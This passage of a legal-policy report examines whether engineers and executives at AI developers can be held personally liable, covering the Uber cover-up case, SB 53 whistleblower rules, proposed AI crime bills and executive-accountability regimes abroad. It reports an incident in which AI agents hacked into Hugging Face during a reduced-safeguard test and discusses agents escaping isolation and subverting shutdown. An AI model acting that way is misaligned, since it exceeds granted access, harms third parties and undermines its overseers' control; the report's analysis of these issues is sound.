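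Prosecutors did not charge Travis Kalanick, the chief executive at the time of the breach, either. The Daily Journal's *FBI agent details communication between Uber executives over breach* (2022) reports that an FBI agent testified about emails in which Kalanick asked Sullivan to make sure they could treat the incident as a bug bounty. According to The Record's *Ex-Uber CSO given three-year probation sentence, avoids prison after guilty verdict*, the judge at the sentencing called Kalanick "at least as culpable as Mr. Sullivan" and asked why he had not faced charges, but the prosecutor declined to answer.

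Sullivan appealed, and the federal appeals court for the western states upheld both convictions in March 2025. He argued that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC about the breach. McKeown (2025), in *USA v. Sullivan*, did not need to decide that, because Uber had such a duty and anyone who wilfully causes a company to break its duty can be guilty of the crime. Sullivan also pointed out that he had told Kalanick. The judges replied that what he told Kalanick did not cover everything he had hidden, and that telling him was not a legal defence.

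Sullivan challenged his misprision conviction by arguing that the agreement with the hackers had retroactively authorised their access, so there was no felony to conceal. The judges disagreed because the hackers needed permission when they entered Uber's systems. The court issued an amended opinion in November 2025, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear the case (*Order List*, 2026).

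The obstruction ruling is more important for AI developers. An AI agent cannot commit a felony, so an engineer who hides what an agent did is not guilty of misprision unless a person committed a felony through the agent. Obstruction does not require an earlier crime, so an engineer who deliberately hid an agent's intrusion from a federal agency already investigating the developer's safety controls could be convicted even if the intrusion was not a crime.

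The judge received 186 letters supporting Sullivan, including some from security chiefs who said they were afraid of going to prison for doing their jobs. He thought they had misunderstood the case, because Sullivan was convicted for the cover-up, not for failing to keep hackers out. But the judge also warned that defendants in similar future cases should expect time in custody.

### Orders, objections and refusals

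Following an employer's orders is not a general defence to a crime. Duress normally requires a threat of death or serious injury, so fear of losing a job is not enough. James Liang, an engineer, went to prison for his part in Volkswagen's deception, and prosecutors tried Mark Forkner, a mid-level pilot, over Boeing's deception.

Instructions can still affect what an employee knew or intended. If a manager and a company lawyer both tell an engineer that a safety report is accurate, the engineer may honestly believe them, but an engineer who knows the report is false cannot rely on their assurances.

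Craig Clark, a lawyer on Sullivan's team, drafted the agreement with the hackers. He testified that Sullivan had changed a true statement about the stolen data into a false one, though Sullivan's lawyer disputed who had made the change. Clark said he raised the problem and Sullivan replied "that it would stay". Clark carried on with the plan. Courthouse News' *Fired Uber attorney testifies against ex-security chief* reports that Uber fired him on the same day as Sullivan, and that he testified only after prosecutors gave him immunity. An email objecting to the change would have made Clark's account harder to dispute, but it would also have proved that he knew the statement was false.

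A written objection is therefore most useful to an employee who acts on it. It can show that the employee took reasonable care, and it makes it hard for the recipient to deny knowing of the danger. Miller's email did both. But an engineer who warns a manager that a safety test is incomplete and then certifies it as complete has created evidence of their own guilt.

Refusing to take part is safer, because personal liability usually depends on participation, but an employee who refuses can still be liable for what they have already done. Someone who has joined a conspiracy also has to withdraw from it clearly, for example by telling the other members, and even then can still be guilty of the original agreement. An employee whose job is to protect people, such as a safety driver, may need to warn someone before walking away. Sullivan now tells other security chiefs to "demand transparency" and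 to quit if their companies ignore them.

Staying silent about a colleague's crime is not normally a crime, because misprision requires some act of concealment. Reporting the crime to the authorities makes it much harder for a prosecutor to argue that the employee meant to hide anything, but an employee who took part could still be prosecuted.

### Protection for AI whistleblowers

An employee who reports a danger may still lose their job. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and covers the most advanced AI models, prohibits developers from punishing certain employees for reporting serious risks and from using contracts to stop them from doing so. In 2024, OpenAI released former employees from agreements under which they could have lost their shares for criticising the company.

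At the federal level, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Congress does not appear to have passed it.

| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A violation of federal law involving AI, a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal AI technology |
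| Whom they can tell | California's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with authority over the problem | Federal regulators, the US attorney general, Congress or a manager |
| What they can win | A court order against the employer, and legal fees | Their job back, double back pay and other damages |

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes most of the harms that have led to lawsuits so far. To qualify, an employee must reasonably believe that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few specified ways, such as a cyberattack that an AI model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A researcher who warned that a chatbot was encouraging individual teenagers to harm themselves would probably not qualify on that ground.

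That researcher might have protection under an older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It covers any employee who reports to the government or a manager what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, or who refuses to take part in a violation. The largest gap in protection is for employees who report something that is dangerous but legal and falls short of a catastrophe. Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects an employee who tells a journalist instead of the authorities.

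Large developers must also give employees covered by SB 53 a way to report risks anonymously within the company, and must share those reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. They do not have to share a report with an officer accused in it, but the other officers and directors will find it harder to claim later that they were not told about the risks.

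## What would new AI laws change for individuals?

The AI safety laws that California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed penalise developers, which are nearly always companies, so these laws barely change the legal position of an engineer or a chief executive. Three American proposals from September 2026 would go further, and one would allow courts to imprison a person for up to 20 years for building a prohibited kind of AI.

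### The laws already passed

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents. Only the attorney general can sue for a violation, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. No clause makes officers liable for the company's violations. The law defines a developer as a "person" who trains a very large model, which could in theory include a human being, but nobody trains such models in their own name. The law also forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and if a chief executive makes one in an interview, the company faces the penalty.

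New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, works much the same way, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators passed in June 2025 required developers to designate senior staff as responsible for compliance, but set no penalty for the people in that role. Illinois's SB 315 also puts its duties on large developers, and adds independent audits from 2028. None of the three appears to provide for fining or imprisoning an officer.

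OpenAI itself might not have broken the new state laws when its agents intruded into Hugging Face, the best-known AI accident so far. According to Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, two lawyers who worked through the statutes concluded that arguably none of them required OpenAI to report the intrusion.

Older California law gives the state an indirect way to penalize individuals. The Unfair Competition Law treats a violation of almost any other law as an unfair business practice. In People v. Toomey (1984), an appeals court made a company's president pay penalties under it because he had taken part in the unlawful practices. The attorney general might seek similar penalties from an executive who personally caused a violation of SB 53, though the executive could argue that SB 53's own penalties are the only ones available for violating it.

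Since January 2026, another California statute, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil suit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule applies to individuals, such as founders and engineers, as well as to companies. The claimant must still prove that the individual was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm.

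The EU AI Act comes closer to naming individuals, since it defines a provider as a "natural or legal person" who develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under their own name or trade mark. Someone who sells AI without a company can therefore be fined, but an employee cannot, because the product carries the employer's name. The maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also lets member states add their own penalties. Italy's AI law of September 2025 required the government to draft new crimes for intentionally or negligently failing to adopt safety measures for AI systems where the failure endangers life. These crimes would apply to individuals, because Italian criminal law punishes people rather than companies.

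### What SB 1047 would have done

California came closest to making executives personally liable with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. An early version required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, so an officer who knowingly signed a false certificate could have gone to prison. Perjury covers only statements that the person knows to be false, though critics said the bill would jail researchers for honest mistakes. Legislators removed the perjury penalty in August 2024. The final text still required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign a yearly statement of compliance, but a false statement would have led only to civil penalties.

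Even so, the signature would have mattered, because a plaintiff suing an officer usually struggles to prove what that officer knew, and a signed statement at least proves that the officer had reason to ask. American securities law also requires signed statements, but with a much heavier penalty. A chief executive who wilfully certifies false accounts can get up to 20 years in prison.

SB 1047 would also have required judges to disregard the legal separation between affiliated companies if those companies had arranged their structure "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and the arrangement would have frustrated recovery. This statutory form of veil piercing would have been easier to use than the ordinary kind because the claimant would not have had to prove complete domination. But it was written for affiliated entities, such as a parent that puts its riskiest model into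 a subsidiary with no money, and it is not clear that the provision would have reached a founder's personal assets.

### Three proposals from September 2026

| | Hawley–Murphy bill | Sanders–Casar bill | Florida proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited act | Running an AI agent that causes hacking damage; building one without reasonable safeguards | Developing or deploying superintelligence; breaking a pause on advanced AI | Controlling an AI system that takes part in a crime |
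| Mental element | Knowledge and some form of recklessness for operators; "reason to know" for developers | None in the sponsors' summary | Unclear |
| Who it covers | Operators and developers of AI agents | Any person or entity | Companies with practical control, and perhaps owners and distributors |
| Penalty | Criminal and civil; the senators have spoken of prison | Up to 20 years for a person; "corporate death penalty" for a company | Fines, restitution, a court-ordered monitor, suspension of business |
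| Defence | None listed, but a developer with reasonable safeguards commits no offence | None listed | None listed |
| Status in early December 2026 | Not law | Not law | Early discussions with state lawmakers |

None of these laws could be used against anyone for the Hugging Face intrusion or the Florida State University shooting, because the US Constitution forbids Congress and the states from punishing conduct that was not a crime when it happened.

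### The Hawley–Murphy bill on hacking by agents

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to cover the people and companies behind AI agents. The Act currently requires proof that a person intended the unauthorised access. To show the effect of this requirement, the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing on 30 September that the reports on OpenAI's agents would read like "a criminal indictment" if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

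How far the bill would close that gap depends on a few words that are reported differently. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. According to a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the operator would have to know that the agent will recklessly cause it. Almost everyone who runs an agent does so knowingly, so in Mills's version the word "knowingly" would protect very few people. In 葉's version, a prosecutor would have to prove that the person knew the agent would cause damage, and nobody has shown that about OpenAI's staff.

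Both versions also attribute recklessness to the agent, although in criminal law recklessness is a person's state of mind. The drafters probably mean the operator's recklessness. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) supports that reading, since it reports that Hawley's bill would make users liable for reckless deployment and AI firms for reckless design.

For developers, though, the reported standard is lower than recklessness. A developer would be liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. "Reason to know" is a phrase from negligence law. Several developers have now disclosed intrusions by their own agents, so any company building a capable agent has reason to know that it could hack. Trials would therefore be almost entirely about whether the safeguards were reasonable.

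It is less clear whether the bill would put any particular person at risk. Murphy argues that executives should be punished and might even go to jail, 葉 reports, and Targeted News Service carried his press release under a headline telling developers to put safety first "or Face Prison Time". But a company cannot go to prison, and convicting it does not convict its officers. Unless the bill defines a developer to include the people who direct the work, a prosecutor would have to prove that an executive took part in the offence or helped with it. That would be harder to prove against an executive who never asked whether a safeguard was on than against the engineer who switched it off.

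Leonard Bailey, former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not bring charges over these incidents under the present Act. He was also unsure that an amendment would help, because hacking laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. His doubt has some force, since under the amendment an employee who carelessly released an AI agent might be liable, while one who carelessly released an ordinary self-copying program still would not be. The senators can reply that AI agents, unlike ordinary programs, choose their own targets.

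Reports also conflict on whether the bill has been introduced. Graham (2026) wrote on 1 October, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, that the senators had introduced it. A day later, LaCasse wrote in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that they had announced plans to do so. Either way, the bill has powerful opponents. Hawley is at odds with the White House, which got AI executives to sign safety commitments on 29 September. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but there is no penalty for breaking them.

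Another of Hawley's bills, the GUARD Act, has moved further but poses less risk to individuals. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April 2026. According to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2026), it would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves or commit violence. As first introduced, the bill provided for fines but no prison term.

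### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the harshest penalty for individuals. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, anyone who tries to violate or get around these prohibitions could get up to 20 years in prison. The ban applies to any "person or entity", so it could cover a salaried researcher as well as a chief executive.

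The summary does not mention a mental element. Courts would almost certainly supply one, as the Supreme Court did in Staples, a case about an unregistered rifle. An attempt also normally requires intent, but a court would still have to decide whether the person must intend to train a superintelligent model or only to train a model.

That question is hard because the bill's definition of superintelligence would include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes it much more narrowly, as a system that exceeds human ability. Under the bill's broader wording, a prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale qualify. A researcher often cannot know what a model will be able to do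 until training is over, and may learn only later how easily others can modify it. American courts strike down criminal laws so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what they forbid, and this definition would invite that challenge.

The definition has also changed. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from 3 September, extended the ban to systems with dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. In the later summary, the new department would instead supervise the removal of such abilities. This change matters more to the person who trained the model than to the company, because it could determine whether that person committed a crime.

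Sanders and Casar compare their penalty with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Federal law makes it a crime to "knowingly participate in the development of" a nuclear weapon, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. That penalty is harsher, but the statute requires that a person act knowingly, which Sanders and Casar's summary does not mention, and few people would be unsure whether they were developing a nuclear weapon. The pause would be easier to enforce than the ban if the final rules defined advanced AI by something measurable, such as the computing power used in training. Researchers would then at least know before starting whether their work was lawful.

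Some of the people the bill might cover support it. Cappelletti quotes a researcher on OpenAI's safety systems team and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who both endorsed it. The bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

### Florida's proposal

Florida attorney general James Uthmeier, who is investigating OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting, proposed new criminal penalties on 8 September. No bill text appears to be public. *Florida AG Proposes Criminal Liability for AI Chatbots That Aid Crimes* (Nair, 2026) is the most detailed account, but it has little legal detail and needs to be checked against a bill. According to Nair, the proposal would cover companies with practical control over a system's design, training, deployment or safety settings, and would build on Florida's existing accomplice law.

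Accomplice liability requires intent, so Uthmeier would find it very hard to charge anyone now. His proposal would apparently let a court judge an AI system by its words and actions, then hold whoever controls it responsible. If so, the state could convict a company without proving that any human wanted the crime. Nair also mentions liability for failing to fix known loopholes. That would be a fairer basis, because a prosecutor would have to show that someone at the company knew of the loophole.

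The penalties Nair describes are ones that a court imposes on businesses. But Nair also writes that liability would extend to owners, controllers and distributors, and to those who profit from the system. If "owners" meant shareholders, the law would override limited liability and expose passive investors to prosecution. Legislators would be very unlikely to accept that. A narrower version that covered only people who control safety settings would apply to a founder who runs the company, and perhaps to the engineer who chose the settings.

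### A crime of failing to prevent harm

Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser in Australia, proposes a crime that only a company could commit. The prosecution would have to prove that the defendant had developed and deployed an AI system, even if only internally, and that the system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute. The prosecution would not have to prove that anyone, human or machine, knew or intended anything. The company would not be convicted if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

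He models his proposal on a 2023 British law under which a large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. He puts the burden of proof on the company because it holds the evidence.

Suppose the law had been in force in July 2026 and the Hugging Face intrusion had done enough damage to reach the threshold. OpenAI, which had built the agents and was running them, would have had to persuade a court that it was reasonable to let the test continue after the alert of 27 June. A prosecutor would not have needed to find out which employee made that decision or what the employee was thinking.

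The main reason for targeting the firm is that when an AI agent does something nobody asked for, no individual may have had the state of mind that a crime requires, and the fault may lie in how the company arranged its testing. Slabe considers a rival solution by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis, who would treat a company's AI as its employee and attribute the AI's conduct to the company. Slabe objects that the quality of the company's safeguards would then not affect its guilt, and that a court would still have to infer a guilty mind from patterns of behaviour.

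Slabe thinks the law should apply to individuals too. In Australia, he led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences that can send officers to prison for up to 25 years. He also argues that a corporate conviction affects individuals anyway, by costing shareholders money and damaging officers' careers. That effect is weaker than it sounds, because an executive may have left the company and sold their shares before the trial.

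Slabe compares his proposal to *Park*, but his rule is harder on the defendant. Under *Park*, an officer only has to produce some evidence that they were powerless to prevent the violation, while under Slabe's proposal a company would have to prove that it took care. That burden is easier to justify for a company, which cannot be imprisoned, than for a person, which is another reason not to extend the offence to executives unchanged.

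He is too confident when he writes that a responsible developer "would have little to worry about". Experts still disagree about which precautions are reasonable for an AI agent, so a careful company could not be sure of proving it had taken them. His wording also fails to cover businesses that deploy a model they did not develop, so they would not be guilty however recklessly they used it.

### Senior managers under the UK's Online Safety Act

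Britain already has offences that apply to technology executives. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires social networks, search engines and similar services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Act and confirmed in 2024 that it covers some AI chatbots, including ones that search several websites and ones that let users share their output.

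An executive can be criminally liable under the Act when the company disobeys the regulator, but not merely because a user came to harm. Ofcom can demand information from a company and require it to name a senior manager who can reasonably be expected to ensure that it complies. If the company then commits an offence by failing to answer or by giving false information, the named manager is also guilty unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. A manager who did not know that the company had named them has a defence. The more serious information offences, including giving false information, carry up to two years in prison.

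If Ofcom finds that a company has broken certain child safety duties, the Act also lets it order the company to take specific steps. Ignoring that order without a reasonable excuse is a crime, again with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. An officer is also guilty if they consented to or connived in the company's offence, or if it happened because of their neglect.

This arrangement addresses the complaint that executives cannot know what the law requires of them, because the regulator must write down what the company has to do before anyone faces prison. But it does not help the first victims, and it depends on being able to reach the executive. When the American message board 4chan ignored Ofcom's requests for information, Ofcom fined the company £20,000 in October 2025, and 4chan's lawyers said it would not pay.

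### Would a *Park* clause work for a frontier developer?

No current proposal copies the responsible corporate officer doctrine, but Congress or a state could do so by adding one sentence to a statute. For example, a law could require developers to isolate an AI agent from the internet whenever they test it with reduced safeguards, and to stop the test if an alert suggests that the agent has escaped isolation. It could make a violation a misdemeanour and extend criminal liability to any officer who had the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation but did not.

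A jury would look at what each officer had the power to do. A head of safety who could only give advice would not be guilty. A security chief who could disconnect the test might be, and so might the head of research who approved it. The chief executive could nearly always have prevented the violation. Several people could be guilty of the same violation, and each might have assumed that someone else was watching.

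The law could avoid that confusion by making each developer name one officer in advance. A company might name someone with an impressive title but no power. Applying the Online Safety Act's standard, whether the person can reasonably be expected to ensure compliance, would help prevent this. Giving the named officer a legal right to stop any test would be a better safeguard, because the person who risks conviction would then have a way to avoid it.

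The powerlessness defence is a harder problem. An officer might argue that nobody knows how to build an agent that never misbehaves. A prosecutor would answer that the officer could have cancelled the test, just as the company in *Park* could have emptied the warehouse. If that answer is sufficient, the defence is never available to an officer with authority over testing.

Much therefore depends on whether the law forbids omitting a precaution or allowing a bad result. Suppose a developer carries out 10,000 test runs a year with every required control in place, and each run still has a one in 100,000 chance that the agent escapes. The chance of at least one escape a year is about 10%. If the crime is letting an agent escape, an officer who did nothing wrong would be guilty roughly one year in ten. The same officer would not be guilty if the crime is running a test without the required isolation.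 An officer could also be powerless to prevent that second crime in a way juries understand, for example because a subordinate had secretly reconnected the machine or the board had overruled an order to stop.

Adding a *Park* clause to SB 53 would not work nearly as well. SB 53 makes developers follow safety plans that they write themselves, so an officer's risk of prosecution would depend on how much the company had promised, and companies could protect their officers by promising less.

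A *Park* clause limited to specific, written precautions would largely answer opponents' long-standing objection that the doctrine punishes people who have done nothing blameworthy, because an officer can find out whether the precautions are in place. Opponents would have a stronger argument against long prison sentences. The judges who upheld three months in jail for the DeCosters relied on the sentence being short, so attaching anything like the Sanders–Casar bill's 20 years to a *Park* clause would be legally risky. President Trump's 2025 order against strict liability crimes would not bind Congress, but it suggests that he would be reluctant to sign a bill containing such a clause.

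The objection most particular to AI is that officers who could be prosecuted over tests with reduced safeguards may prefer not to run them, even though the tests reveal what a model can do. Legislators could lessen this problem by requiring the tests as well as the isolation. They would also have to update the required precautions as agents improved, whereas food regulators rarely have to update their rules on rats.

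### Could Congress stop the states?

A federal law might override state versions of any of these offences. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. The order puts financial and legal pressure on states, but it cannot override their statutes. Only Congress can do that, or a federal agency using power that Congress has given it. *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*, from Sen. Chris Murphy's office, describes a bill to repeal the order so that states would not lose federal funds for passing AI safeguards.

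In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The override's effect on individuals would depend on what counted as a state AI law. A crime written specifically for chatbots, like Uthmeier's, and a *Park* clause in SB 53 probably would count. Manslaughter, ordinary negligence and general consumer protection law are much less likely to count, unless Congress chose broad wording. The suits against Sam Altman and the Character.AI founders rest mainly on general laws of this kind, so an override limited to AI-specific laws would leave most of those claims intact.

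## Does threatening individuals make products safer?

People who propose punishing executives assume that managers who could lose their money or freedom will make safer products. Economic theory supports that assumption only under certain conditions. Britain, Australia and South Korea have all made senior managers answer for some of their companies' failures. Research there has found changes in how managers work, but no clear evidence that the public or employees are harmed less.

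### When is the company's liability enough?

If a company must pay for all the harm its products do, and has the money, it will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. It will also want managers who do the same. Punishing the managers as well may achieve little, and the company will have to pay them more to accept the risk.

This reasoning fails for a judgment-proof company, one that could not pay for all the harm it caused, because it cannot lose more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000, who would lose no more money by causing $100,000 of harm than by causing $30,000. People and companies in this position take too little care, and they also start dangerous activities that they would avoid if they had to pay in full.

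Imagine an AI developer worth $20 billion that is about to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. A precaution costing $500 million would remove the risk. The manager who has to decide whether to take it has $10 million in personal assets.

| Who bears the loss | Expected loss without the precaution | Is the precaution worth $500 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion | Yes |
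| A developer that could pay in full | $1 billion | Yes |
| A developer worth $20 billion | $200 million | No |
| The same developer and its manager together | $200.1 million | No |

The precaution costs half as much as the harm it is expected to prevent, but this developer saves money by skipping it. The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $50 billion to lose. Making the manager liable too adds almost nothing to what the victims could collect.

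The manager's calculation is different, because the shareholders would pay for the precaution. A manager on a fixed salary gains nothing by skipping it, so even an expected personal loss of $100,000 (1% of $10 million) is a reason to buy it. But if the manager receives a bonus of 0.1% of profits, skipping it adds $500,000 to the bonus, which is more than the expected loss, so the threat of a lawsuit is too weak. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) argue that managers' pay contracts often undermine enforcement, whether the law targets the company or the managers.

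The threat of prison can deter people who have too little money to be deterred by fines, because they can still lose years of freedom. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) treat prison as a second-best option, since society has to pay for it and loses the person's work. In the example, a prison term would have to be as bad for the manager as losing $50 million to outweigh the bonus. If only one disaster in five led to a conviction, the term would have to be as bad as losing $250 million.

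A founder with a large stake is even harder to deter. One who owns 20% of the developer gains $100 million by skipping the precaution and takes a 1% chance of losing shares worth $4 billion, an expected loss of $40 million. For a 1% chance of prison to offset the remaining $60 million, prison would have to be as bad for the founder as losing $6 billion. Few people weigh prison this way, and many would give up a lot of money to avoid any real chance of it. But based on these figures, the threat seems to work best on salaried managers, who may have less power over the company's strategy than its founder does.

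### Why a rich company may still have careless staff

Even a company that can pay for all the harm it causes may be unable to make its employees careful, because the most it can usually do to them is stop their pay or dismiss them. *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) gives an example in which an accident would do $500,000 of harm. Taking care costs the employee $2,000 in effort and cuts the chance of an accident from 4% to 1%, which reduces the expected harm by $15,000.

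If the employer can withhold at most about $32,000 in wages, taking care saves the employee only 3% of that, or roughly $970, so the employee will not bother. If the state can also fine the employee $100,000, taking care saves about $4,000, which makes it worthwhile. The employer has to raise wages to cover the risk of the fine, but still saves money overall because it pays for fewer accidents.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the company should be strictly liable, while employees should be punished only if they were at fault. A careful employee then has nothing to fear, and the threat of prison costs society very little as long as people respond to it. They also doubted that even most chief executives had several million dollars. That is out of date for the founders of leading AI developers, but the argument about limited wealth still applies to an engineer, and to a founder whose product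 could do $100 billion of harm.

Their model assumes that courts can tell who was careful. They often can't in a large team, and an employee who expects to escape blame will take less care. Reinier Kraakman, a law professor, argued in 1984 that holding only the company liable can fail because the company has too little money, the penalties are too small or too many offences go undetected. Adding individual liability helps most when a particular manager could have stopped the offence.

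Heavier penalties on a company can also discourage monitoring within it. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) examines why companies police their own staff. An internal investigation may prevent some wrongdoing, but it also produces evidence that prosecutors can use against the company. Hamdani and Klement similarly show that penalties harsh enough to destroy a professional firm might discourage its members from monitoring each other. One remedy is to reduce the penalty for companies that investigate and report, as prosecutors did for Uber after its new management disclosed the data breach.

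### The UK's Senior Managers Regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. It wrote that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". Britain introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime for banks in March 2016 and later extended it to insurers and most other financial firms.

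Regulators must approve each senior manager, and the firm must write down what that person is responsible for. If the firm breaks the rules in that area, regulators can fine or ban a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Under the certification part, the firm itself must check each year that less senior staff who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs. A separate offence, recklessly causing a bank to fail, carries up to seven years in prison, but nobody appears to have been convicted of it.

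The most detailed evaluation comes from the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the regulators that run the regime. Its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) surveyed 140 banks and insurers, and 120 replied. Among the senior managers who answered, 94% thought the regime had changed behaviour in the industry for the better. Half of the firms thought it had made the industry more risk-averse, and 83% said it had not made senior roles difficult to fill.

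These answers are weak evidence that banking became safer, because people were telling their own regulator what they thought of its rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority itself advised some caution about them. Reid notes in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample covered less than 10% of the roughly 1,500 firms concerned. The high response rate makes it less likely that only supporters of the rules answered, but respondents may still have told the regulator what it wanted to hear.

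The evaluation also drew on a survey of bank and building society employees by an independent body, the Banking Standards Board. The share who agreed that their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This evidence is more persuasive because the employees were judging their bosses rather than themselves, although the group surveyed had changed and other banking reforms were taking effect over the same period.

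The evidence on pay was less encouraging. Firms reported nearly 400 serious incidents between 2014 and 2018 that led them to cut someone's bonus or other variable pay, but the officials could not show that the regime had made such cuts larger or more frequent. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, had earlier surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions. According to Mondaq, the survey found more caution at the top but less evidence of change among other staff.

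Australia adopted a similar regime for banks in 2018. In *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, Sheedy and Canestrari‐Soh (2023) combined a survey with 41 interviews at 15 organisations, speaking to both accountable executives and their subordinates. They found that executives felt more accountable and managed risk more diligently. Interviewing subordinates is better than asking executives alone, but the study measured attitudes and working habits, not losses to customers.

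Regulators punish few people under the UK regime, so if it works, frequent punishment is not the reason. MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* (2020) reports that by September 2020 the Financial Conduct Authority, the other main regulator, had opened 34 investigations under the regime and imposed one fine. In the best-known early case, the two regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, a total of £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower.

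A later case is closer to a product failure. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that malfunctioned, and many could not reach their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not doing enough to check that TSB's supplier was ready. The regulator did not have to prove that he knew the system would fail.

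Hickman (2023), in *Reforming Bank Culture*, judged the regime suitable in principle but said it was falling short in practice. *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025), which she co-wrote, concludes that the lack of enforcement matters little except as a signal. That is plausible for people who value their reputation and need a regulator's approval to work, but it would be less true of an AI founder, who needs no such approval.

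HM Treasury (2025) proposed to reduce the regime's burden without lowering standards, and in October 2026 the regulators followed with their own plans. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026), one regulator estimates that the changes would save firms £229.9 million a year. Most of the people affected rank below senior managers, so the plans are better evidence of the cost of checking large numbers of staff than of whether accountability at the top works.

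### South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act

South Korea's law is much harsher. Under the Serious Accidents Punishment Act, in force since January 2022, the head of a business must set up and fund a working safety system. If someone dies because the head failed to do so, the penalty is at least one year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won (roughly $700,000). The company can be fined up to 5 billion won.

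The Act covers deaths at work and what it calls serious civic accidents, including those caused by badly designed or manufactured products. A civic accident counts as serious if it kills at least one person or leaves at least ten with injuries or illnesses that take months to treat. The Act followed a disaster in which disinfectants for household humidifiers damaged the lungs of thousands of people. It defines a product as a movable good, so it would cover a faulty robot but probably not a chatbot.

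The law applied to larger workplaces two years before smaller ones, which allows a rough comparison between them. The labour ministry counts deaths in accidents that its inspectors investigate for possible safety violations.

| Year | Deaths at larger workplaces (50 or more workers) | Deaths at smaller workplaces | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, before the Act | 248 | 435 | 683 |
| 2022, larger workplaces covered | 256 | 388 | 644 |
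| 2023 | 244 | 354 | 598 |
| 2024, Act extended to workplaces with five or more workers | 250 | 339 | 589 |

The threat of prison does not appear to have quickly made workplaces safer. From 2021 to 2023, deaths fell by less than 2% at the larger workplaces, where the threat applied, and by almost 19% at the smaller ones, which the Act did not yet cover. Total deaths rose slightly in 2025.

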